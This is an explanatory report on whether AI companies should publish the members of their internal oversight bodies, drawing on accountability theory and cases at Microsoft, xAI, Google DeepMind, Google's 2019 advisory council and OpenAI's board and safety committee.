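# Should AI companies publish who sits on their internal oversight bodies? Anonymity and disclosure of members

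## Oversight bodies inside AI companies and what can be disclosed about their members

Companies that build advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. To check those decisions, several have set up oversight bodies, standing groups that review, advise on or block what the company does. Some companies publish the members' names. Others announce only that a body exists, or name only its chair. The choice affects how well outsiders can hold the body accountable. It also affects the members, who may come under pressure from colleagues, investors, campaigners or strangers. Scientific journals, universities and government agencies have faced the same choice about their reviewers for decades.

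The literature on these bodies is small. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), one of the fuller guides, uses "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. It divides the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and what resources it has. Whether to publish the members' names is not one of the five, though the answer is relevant to most of them.

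### Kinds of oversight body

The members of a board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, are directors who have legal duties to the company and can, as a board, overrule its executives. Companies listed on a stock exchange have to name their directors in their filings, so the members of these committees are rarely anonymous.

A management group consists of employees and is usually the oversight body closest to the work. Its members read the test results for a new model and recommend whether to release it. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI announced such a group, its Safety Advisory Group, in December 2023. The outlet said the company's leadership would decide on the group's reports and the directors could reverse those decisions. Members of a management group know a great deal but have little independence, because the executives whose plans they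 review pay their salaries.

An external ethics council is made up of academics, campaigners or former officials, who usually work part-time and can only advise. Google's 2019 council lasted about a week. Axon, which makes Tasers, kept one for three years. Nine of the council's eleven members then resigned after the company announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues count the episode among the field's failures.

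Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. It influences the company through these directors and does not review models itself. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, is a mixed form. Its members are outsiders, but Meta funds their work through a trust.

### Items and audiences of disclosure

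A company that promises to be open about an oversight body could mean any of these:

- existence: that there is such a body;
- mandate: what it reviews, and whether it advises or decides;
- selection rules: who appoints the members, for how long, and on what grounds they can lose their seats;
- roster: who the members are, with or without their roles and affiliations;
- conflicts of interest: financial or personal ties that could bend a member's judgement, and any recusal, meaning a member's withdrawal from a decision because of such a tie;
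- attendance: who took part in a given decision;
- votes: how the members divided, as a bare tally or name by name;
- reasons: why the body decided as it did.

Anonymity, which withholds who the members of an oversight body are, is different from confidentiality, which withholds what they said or decided. A body can have one without the other. A committee of directors may publish its membership but keep its minutes secret permanently, while a court-like panel could publish long, unsigned reasons for its decisions.

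Disclosing one item can also reveal another. If a company publishes the roster, the attendance and a tally of seven to nil, it has revealed how every member present voted. A conflict-of-interest statement can identify an unnamed member, because "a former head of biosecurity at a rival laboratory" may describe only one person. A company that wants to keep its members anonymous therefore has to check whether its other disclosures identify them.

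A company can also disclose different items to its own staff, a regulator, an outside auditor and the general public. For example, it might show the roster to every employee, file the conflicts of interest with a regulator, let an auditor read the minutes and give the public only the mandate. Calling the members "anonymous" therefore means little without specifying from whom.

### Which parts of accountability need a name

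How much a missing item matters depends on what accountability is. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's widely cited article on the institutions of the European Union, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist, and need not be the actor's superior. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. For a similar reason, he argues that transparency is not enough, since published information may not reach a forum able to examine it. On this view, a list of names on a company's website could help a forum hold the company to account, but publishing the list is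 not itself accountability.

An oversight body is both an actor and a forum in the scheme. When it questions the team that wants to release a model, the team is the actor and the body is the forum. When directors, a regulator or the press ask the body why it allowed the release, the body is the actor. The dispute over members' names concerns this second role.

An oversight body can explain its decisions without naming its members by giving its reasons collectively, and a chair or spokesperson can answer questions for the whole group. A regulator can find a decision badly reasoned without knowing who made it. But to find that the members lacked the expertise to make it, or that one of them held shares in the company, the regulator must know who they were or trust someone who does. A fine falls on the company, so it doesn't require members' names. Dismissal requires a name, but only the person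 doing the dismissing has to know it. Damage to a member's reputation is the only consequence that requires the name to be public.

Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that an outsider can seldom tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for his or her own part. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate. He argues that equal blame suits only special cases, such as small collegiate bodies, because it ignores the differences between what people did.

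If a company publishes the names of its review group but keeps the votes secret, and the group then approves a model that does serious harm, every member attracts the same blame, including one who argued for weeks against the release. To treat that member fairly, the public would need attribution, the link between a particular vote or opinion and the person who gave it. With only a roster, the public can't tell which members deserve blame, unless the body is small and really does decide as one.

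### The case for publishing names

Publishing members' names lets outsiders check things that the company would otherwise only assert, most obviously the members' competence. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests, had advised the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and had once worked for OpenAI. Readers could weigh his expertise against his old tie to the company, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had announced only "an independent expert".

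Publishing members' names also helps outsiders judge a committee's independence. When OpenAI (2024) announced its safety committee, it listed Sam Altman, the chief executive, among the directors leading it. Anyone could see that the man in charge of the company's projects would help make recommendations about their safety. If the company had said only that four directors led the committee, the description would have been accurate, but outsiders would not have known to object to Altman's role.

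Publishing members' names also lets the public see when they leave or are replaced. The Axon resignations carried weight because the public knew who had sat on the council and could count how many had left. A member of an anonymous body who resigns in protest has to break anonymity to be heard, and the public cannot see when a company quietly replaces its most critical reviewer.

Employees have their own reason to know who the members are. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact point for whistleblowers if employees trust it, know of its commitment to protect them, and can find at least one member with relevant experience. An engineer who thinks a research lead is hiding a safety flaw can hardly report it to a board whose members are unknown, since the research lead might be one of them. A company can meet this need by sharing the list of members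 with employees only.

Finally, naming members gives them another reason to be careful, because they know that colleagues, future employers and the press will connect them with a reckless approval. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence in its own right, and cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed under allegations of nepotism and corruption.

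### The case for anonymity

Opponents of disclosure worry about that same exposure. Product managers, investors, large customers and governments all have a motive to influence a group that can hold up a product worth billions of dollars, and they will not know whom to contact if its members are anonymous.

Some of the pressure could be violent. *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, a Decoder podcast interview from spring 2026, begins with a note on attacks on Altman's home. This is weak evidence about the risk to committee members, because Altman is among the best-known people in the industry and a member is likely to attract far less attention. But a member also has less protection, and the attention would grow quickly after a disputed decision.

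Publishing members' names can also put their careers at risk. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a reviewer who blocks a release may later need a job from the people whose work it delayed. A reviewer who approves a model that later causes harm may face years of hostile coverage for a judgement that was reasonable at the time. Either prospect could make members guarded in meetings, where the company most needs them to be blunt. Disclosure could also reduce the number of candidates. Few people can assess whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of them will decline a seat that comes with publicity, while those who accept may be the ones who like the attention. The company may also be tempted to pick members for how a public list will look.

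These arguments are serious, but for AI companies they rest mostly on reasoning and a few incidents. The better evidence on how much anonymity adds to candour or recruitment comes from peer review and other older institutions.

Withholding members' names from the public protects them from strangers, journalists and campaigners. Withholding the names from the teams under review protects members from lobbying by colleagues, at least until those colleagues find out who they are. Neither protects members from their employer, who appoints them and so knows who they are. The executive who sets a member's pay and can end the appointment often has the strongest interest in the outcome. Secrecy may even make matters worse, because outsiders can't see how the company treats a reviewer who says no. Members who fear their employer need other protection, such as fixed terms, rules against removal for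 an unwelcome decision, or an appointer outside management.

Sorting the arguments by audience narrows the disagreement considerably. With an internal roster, staff know whom to approach. A regulator or auditor with a confidential list can check for conflicts of interest. The remaining arguments for a public list are reputation, visible turnover, and the chance for people the company did not select to judge its appointments.

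### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft publishes much more about how its AI oversight is structured than about who carries it out. According to its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a board committee oversees AI policy, a Responsible AI Council brings business leaders together with people from research, policy and engineering, and an Office of Responsible AI writes the internal rules and reviews sensitive uses.

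Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* names the council's two leaders, Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. It identifies the other members only by rank, as corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business. An outsider therefore knows the anonymity set, the group that the unnamed members belong to, but not which people in it are members. The company discloses more about the workload, reporting more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Those totals don't show how much the reviewers stopped.

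Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a separate route for decisions on the most capable models. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", receive the test results and a recommendation, and make the final decision. The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be released in a secure and trustworthy manner. The framework publishes these criteria but identifies the decision-makers only by role. Even a reader who works out which officers Microsoft means cannot tell whether one of them or a delegate gave a particular approval. Employees may report concerns about the process anonymously, but this does not affect whether reviewers are named.

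Microsoft's AETHER committee (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) is even less transparent. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues cited it as a body that advises the company's leadership. Microsoft's current overview lists it under research, as a group that keeps the responsible AI programme up to date with new issues. The committee may have lost its advisory role, or Microsoft may only have reworded the description. With no public roster or published decisions, outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

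In a 2023 statement on its safety policies, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's release, and put several models, including GPT-4, through the process. The board's existence and mandate were therefore public, but its members' names apparently were not. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

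If that account is right, a public roster would not have prevented the test, because Microsoft bypassed the board. It would have told reporters and worried employees whom to ask. A duty to disclose every release that skipped review would have been more useful. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised partnership with Microsoft in April 2026, and it is unclear whether the joint board still meets.

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, discloses less than Microsoft. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, the company refers to "internal governance structures" and to "risk owners", who have responsibility for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents. Its rules for accepting a model's remaining risk set out what evidence counts, but identify the decision-maker only as "xAI". Risk owners may work well inside the company, since individual accountability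 in Bovens's sense requires a person who answers for a defined task. Nobody outside can put a question to one.

### Current practice

In late 2026, the oversight bodies with public member lists are mostly made up of directors, trustees and outsiders. Companies least often name the members of the employee groups that see the evidence on a new model first. For example, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations help justify the company's judgement that a model's risks are acceptable, but the group's membership does not appear to be public.

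| Company | Body | Kind | Public roster, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trust that elects directors | Yes |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Management group | No full public roster found |
| Meta | Oversight Board | Outsiders who rule on content | Yes |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Committee of directors | Yes |
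| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council | Management group | Two leaders named; others by rank only |
| Microsoft | AETHER | Internal research and advisory committee | No public roster found |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Deployment Safety Board | Joint review group | No public roster found; current status unclear |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; Safety Advisory Group | Committee of directors; management group | Yes for the committee; no public roster found for the advisory group |
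| xAI | "Risk owners" | Individuals responsible for particular risks | No public roster found |

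## Google: an ethics board with no published names and a council that lasted about a week

Google has tried both withholding and publishing the names of its AI advisers. When it bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, and for years neither company would say who sat on it. In 2019 Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders, published a short biography of each, and cancelled the council nine days later. The comparison is rough, because the ethics board dealt with distant risks from inside the company, while the council's part-time advisers were to discuss technology already in use.

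### The DeepMind ethics board

Google reportedly paid £400 million for DeepMind and agreed as part of the sale to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology. The companies did not confirm the board's existence when they announced the sale. The public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, according to Hern (2017) in the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported the plan, drawing on a magazine profile of Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive.

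DeepMind's executives later cited the board as a sign that the company was trying to "lead the way" on ethics. But three years after the sale, Hern reported that DeepMind still refused to say who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had officially met. DeepMind could have confirmed a meeting without identifying any members. Because it did not, outsiders could not tell whether the board was active or existed only in the terms of the sale.

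Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, said in 2015 that he wanted to publish the board members' names. When reporters and academics asked again in 2016, he did not give them. According to Nature World News, he replied that the board would focus on general-purpose learning systems and that the risks it had been set up to consider were decades away. He had also played down the board's importance, calling it "one component of the whole apparatus". A year later he described its subject as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and put the outlook at 10 to 30 years.

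These remarks are the closest thing to a public reason for the silence, but they make a weak case for anonymity. Suleyman was explaining why the names mattered little, and he did not claim that members would face lobbying or speak less freely if they were named. If the board's hard decisions were decades away, its members had less to fear from publicity than people who were delaying a product launch, and DeepMind could have named them with little risk.

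The secrecy also made it hard to see what the board was responsible for. In 2016 *New Scientist* revealed that DeepMind had obtained patient data from England's National Health Service, data that critics called "legally inappropriate" for it to hold. DeepMind had set up a separate panel of nine experts to review its health work, though an outsider might have expected the ethics board to do that. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, from October 2017, originally said it was unclear how the health partnerships were reviewed. The editors later removed that sentence and added a note about the panel. Publishing the ethics board's mandate would have prevented this confusion without naming anyone.

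When asked what gave Google the right to choose the ethics board's members with no outside check, Suleyman acknowledged the problem and said he had made the same point to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He added that Google was a corporation and that everyone involved had to think about the question.

Later reporting indicates that the board met at least once. A LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* quotes his account of a gathering at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which the reviewer identifies as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there, and both then helped start OpenAI, which became DeepMind's rival. In Mallaby's telling, they used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. The passage describes Hassabis's anger, and Musk and Hoffman might tell the story differently.

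Keeping the board secret from the public did not protect DeepMind from the people who attended its meetings. For that, it needed confidentiality about its plans and a rule on conflicts of interest. A published roster in 2015 would not have revealed that two participants might back a competitor. But once OpenAI had launched, anyone with the list could have asked whether Musk and Hoffman still had seats, if they had been members rather than guests. Nature World News noted that Musk had also invested in DeepMind, an earlier tie that outsiders would have wanted to consider.

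### DeepMind Ethics & Society

In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research group called DeepMind Ethics & Society, and this time it named outsiders. According to Quartz, the group had six independent fellows, eight full-time researchers and nine partner institutions. DeepMind planned to expand it to 25 full-time staff within a year and to publish all its research, on subjects such as algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons. In *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics described the fellows, who included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as "independent advisors" who would help provide oversight.

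The fellows may not have been able to provide much oversight of DeepMind. They studied the effects of AI in general, and Quartz saw no indication that they would examine the company's own work. DeepMind named the fellows but kept secret the members of its separate ethics board, which was supposed to oversee the company. A casual reader could easily have mistaken the fellows for that board and concluded that DeepMind had disclosed its members.

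### The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

In 2018 many Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company supplied AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from the work and adopted AI Principles, which included a ban on building weapons. In 2019 it set up an ethics council, which ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* described as an attempt to avoid another backlash.

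Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the council on 26 March. Kent Walker was Google's president of global affairs, the part of the company that handles policy and lobbying. He named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy;
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician in South Africa;
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath;
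- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state;
- De Kai, a specialist in natural language processing;
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher;
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull;
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

The eight members were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss topics such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work. Walker told an audience in San Francisco that he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", as The Japan Times (2019) reported. Google had disclosed much more about this council than DeepMind had about its board. But Google did not explain in the announcement how it had chosen the members, or what would happen if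 someone objected to one of them.

People objected almost at once, mainly to James. On 20 and 21 March, less than a week before the announcement, she had posted tweets attacking international recognition of gender identity and a US anti-discrimination bill. Packt Hub reproduced tweets in which she wrote that the bill would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males". In *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, a Vox report, Piper (2019) wrote that critics also pointed to the Heritage Foundation's scepticism about climate change. Piper added that choosing Gibbens had revived old disputes, since she ran a drone company and the Maven protests had been about drones.

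Acquisti was the first to leave, saying that the council was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". On 1 April a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding James's removal. They mentioned in it that a professor had already resigned, so Acquisti withdrew before the petition was published, though accounts often reverse the order.

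The number of signatures rose quickly. Business Insider counted more than 500 employees, and by 2 April Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported more than 1,000. ITPro later reported more than 2,300 but called the signatories "industry players", so it is unclear whether all of them worked for Google. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 Google employees.

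Much of the letter concerned technology. The signatories argued that the harms of AI fall most heavily on people who already suffer discrimination, and gave examples such as systems that do not recognise trans people and surveillance tools that profile immigrants. They wanted Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019). This objection bore directly on the council's first task, examining a policy on face recognition. According to the letter (reproduced in Boing Boing, 2019), the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice by saying that she brought "diversity of thought".

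Bryson, defending her decision to stay, wrote of James that "believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people". She did not say whom she meant, and because the members' names were public, the remark put all the others under suspicion. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, known as ATEAC, before it had ever met. Walker's updated post read, "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted."

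### Bryson's account

*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) is the fullest account by a member. The first meeting was a few weeks away, and Google had set aside a whole day of it for a "stress test" of its draft policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of the time it expected from members over the year. The Google staff Bryson spoke to seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying people and reading their behaviour, such as posture, laughter or the way someone holds a pen on a tablet.

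She also recounted that Google said it wanted members who knew things its own staff did not, differed widely from one another, and would speak forcefully and frankly but be willing to listen and change their minds. In her view, Google got the council it wanted. She stressed that it was an advisory council, not an ethics board, that it was never meant to control Google, and that its purpose was to bring in people the company would never employ.

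Bryson concluded that Google would probably keep a policy no outsiders had tested, and that this would make everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf people had attacked the council. She blamed both Google and the council's critics. Bryson's press page lists a 2019 headline in which a panel member says Google "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves".

Her account draws on inside knowledge of the agenda and some of the staff, but it is still a prediction, because neither she nor anyone else had seen the council work. A day of argument might have improved the policy a good deal, or Google might have changed nothing. Google never published a report on the discussions, so there is no way to find out.

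In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that Burns had gone on to run the CIA. She also quoted a history of the Heritage Foundation in which allies of Donald Trump criticised James's leadership, and a successor who spoke of "institutionalizing Trumpism" replaced her in 2021. Bryson seems to imply that James was more moderate than her critics supposed. That is a fair warning about judging someone in a week from a short biography, but it doesn't answer the employees' main complaint, which rested on James's own recent words about trans people.

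### Whether publication destroyed the council

The episode could be read as a warning against publishing names. Google named its advisers, the names drew a protest, and the protest ended a council that might have done some good. The events did happen in that order, and employees could not have organised against the members without knowing who they were.

The signatories had asked Google to remove only one member. Google could have removed her, kept her and explained why, or postponed the first meeting while it reconsidered. Instead, it dismissed all eight members. Publishing the names made the protest possible, but Google itself chose to end the council, as Bryson acknowledges in her criticism.

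Google probably could not have kept this council secret. Eight well-known people with jobs elsewhere were going to meet four times, talk about what they had learned and contribute to a public report. DeepMind had tried to keep its board's existence quiet, and it leaked anyway. If James's membership had come out after the council had advised on face recognition, critics would have attacked the advice as well as the appointment, and Google might have had to reconsider the policy.

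There is good evidence for the other interpretation, that publication exposed a poor selection process before the council had any influence. James's tweets had been public for days when Google announced her appointment. Gibbens's business was obviously contentious at a company that had just been through Maven. The people choosing the members either missed these things or misjudged how staff would react. The members hardly knew who their colleagues were. Bryson recalled an email that "finally revealed" the other names, which she put off looking up because she was busy.

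Her description of the criteria complicates this interpretation, because it suggests that Google deliberately chose outspoken people who disagreed with one another and was not simply careless. The employees objected to the criteria as much as to the vetting. They did not think a range of opinion justified seating someone whose organisation campaigned against protections for people the technology might harm. Because Google had not published the criteria, the employees had to dispute them by disputing the appointment of Kay Coles James.

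On balance, the evidence suggests that publishing the members' names exposed a real problem, early enough that no advice had to be withdrawn. But this did not lead to a better council. Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" and later that month reportedly disbanded the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work (Engadget, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*). Bryson was right that something had been lost, even if publication was not the cause.

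Anonymity may have spared DeepMind's ethics board a protest of this kind, but it also meant that nobody outside could tell whether Google had picked the members well. The board left almost no public sign of having done anything.

### What consultation before appointment would have changed

Google could have consulted several groups before it announced the council, most simply by showing each candidate the full list of proposed members before they accepted. A candidate with doubts about a colleague could then have raised them or declined in private instead of resigning in public, and Google would have had an early warning. James's appointment may have led Acquisti to resign, but this is a guess, because his statement did not name her.

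Google could also have shown a shortlist to groups of employees, including organisers of the protest against Maven and representatives of LGBTQ staff. They would surely have objected to James, and probably to Gibbens. Google might then have looked for a different conservative and a different drone expert, or kept James and Gibbens with its reasons ready and a fair idea of how many people would object.

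Such consultation has drawbacks. A shortlist sent to dozens of employees would probably leak, and candidates would then face publicity without having a seat. Some would refuse to risk that for four meetings a year. Well-organised staff could gain something close to a veto, which would conflict with Google's wish for advisers unlike its own people. If it had become public that Google had dropped James after employees complained, the company would have faced different critics.

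A company can avoid some of this by consulting on the criteria before it names any candidates. Google could have announced that it wanted a council with wide political differences and asked what limits, if any, people thought there should be. It could have invited nominations and published rules for dealing with a challenge to a member. None of that would have resolved the disagreement between staff who thought James's views disqualified her and managers who thought the council was meant to include a range of views. But Google would have had to decide its own position before asking eight people to join.

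### Google DeepMind's councils in 2026

Google has since relied mainly on internal bodies. Schuett and colleagues, in an early version of their guide, described an Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind that oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. By March 2026 the laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, was describing its Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal review group. This council may be the same committee under a new name.

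Most public information about the membership comes from three company documents. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a page on its website, names the two co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council and the head of the AGI Safety Council. According to a post by Google DeepMind (2025), the AGI Safety Council studies risks and recommends safety measures. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, mentions two other bodies.

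| Body | Task | Members named |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility |
| AGI Safety Council | Analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures | Its leader, Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist |
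| Launch Review forum | Approves the release of new models | None |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises directors and management on the long-term effects of AGI | None; described as senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company |

Employees and reporters know of three people they can send questions to, which is more than DeepMind offered in 2014. But all three are senior insiders, and the other members are not public. Google names nobody on the forum that approves releases, although that body has the most direct say over whether the public gets a new model. The AGI Futures Council is a little less opaque, since Alphabet's directors are publicly known.

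Google discloses more about its reasons for releasing a model than about the people who accepted them. When it launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and why it had judged the release safe. It also named outside organisations that had assessed the model, such as Apollo Research, or received early access to it, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Experts can therefore challenge the company's reasoning, but they cannot learn whether either safety council disagreed, asked for changes or has ever advised against a release. Google's website describes the councils' work in general terms and lists no decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether their advice makes a difference. Google could publish a yearly count of the projects a council had stopped or altered without naming any more members.

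Two changes at Google in August 2026 have made these gaps more important. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis had given up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division whose president had announced and cancelled the 2019 council. Some staff feared that working closer to the company's lobbyists would make the team lose its independence and get worse at spotting dangers in new models. It is unclear whether the move changed who sits on the Responsibility and Safety Council or whom its members report to.

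## OpenAI: its 2023 board, its safety committee and its internal advisory group

In 2023, OpenAI's most powerful oversight body was its board of directors, whose members were publicly known. That November, the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reasons. Most of them lost their seats within days. The company has since added three oversight bodies: a committee of directors, a management group, and a council that outsiders know mainly from a letter addressed to it. OpenAI names the members of the committee but not those of the management group.

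### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Three of the six directors worked for the company: its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman.

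The directors said in their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. Many people guessed that the directors had seen something dangerous in the company's research. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not give the actual reason.

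The directors came under pressure from people with a lot of money at stake. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Other investors pushed for Altman's return, and some reportedly considered suing. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion and was unlikely to survive the company's collapse.

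More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of the few who did not sign. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* summarises his account of the episode.

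Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors. Fortune (2024) described the three who left as the members focused on AGI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later resigned, told the magazine that staff who wanted to publish work on AGI's risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence. By the following spring at least seven employees working on AGI safety had left OpenAI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

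The directors' reasons became public slowly. In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In an article for *The Economist* that month, she and McCauley argued that companies like OpenAI could not be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

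Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The directors therefore had a detailed written case when they acted, but the public did not learn of it until March 2025, about 16 months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* published an extract from Keach Hagey's book on Altman. More came out that October, when Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

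Altman's side also has some support from a review that the law firm WilmerHale conducted for the new board. The firm concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It found that they had removed him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond, and that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not prompted the decision. OpenAI published a summary of these findings but not the report itself, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence.

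The case shows the difference between disclosing directors' names and disclosing their reasons, which people often confuse. The public knew the directors' names but hardly any of their reasons for firing Altman. Employees and investors knew whom to press, which is what defenders of anonymity fear, but they worked with the directors or had invested in the company and would have known who they were without a public list. Explaining the decision might have won the directors some allies. Employees who were deciding whether to sign the letter could read Altman's messages and the board's one vague sentence, and most of them sided with Altman.

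The directors may have had good reasons for saying little. Much of Sutskever's memo drew on screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and publishing them would have exposed her while Altman might still return. Lawyers may also have told the directors to be careful. But some of the directors' complaints did not depend on an informant, and they could have said on the first day that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT's release or his ownership of the fund. It is hard to know whether this would have been enough, since the planned share sale gave staff a strong reason to want him back whatever he had done.

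### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very capable AI, left the company. Leike said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI has published the names of the committee's members from the beginning.

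| Date | Members announced |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman; employees Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joins |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joins |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |
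| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins; Kolter is still chair |

Critics immediately used the first list to point out that six of the original nine members, including Altman, worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. IT Brew, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, ran the headline *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*. The other five employees were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Their presence was defensible because they knew the models better than any outsider could, but they would be judging safeguards that they or their colleagues had built.

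OpenAI also said the committee would consult outside experts and named two of them, former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce and former Justice Department official John Carlin. IT Brew noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many others there were or how much influence they had. Outsiders could criticise the committee's composition in detail but could say very little about the experts.

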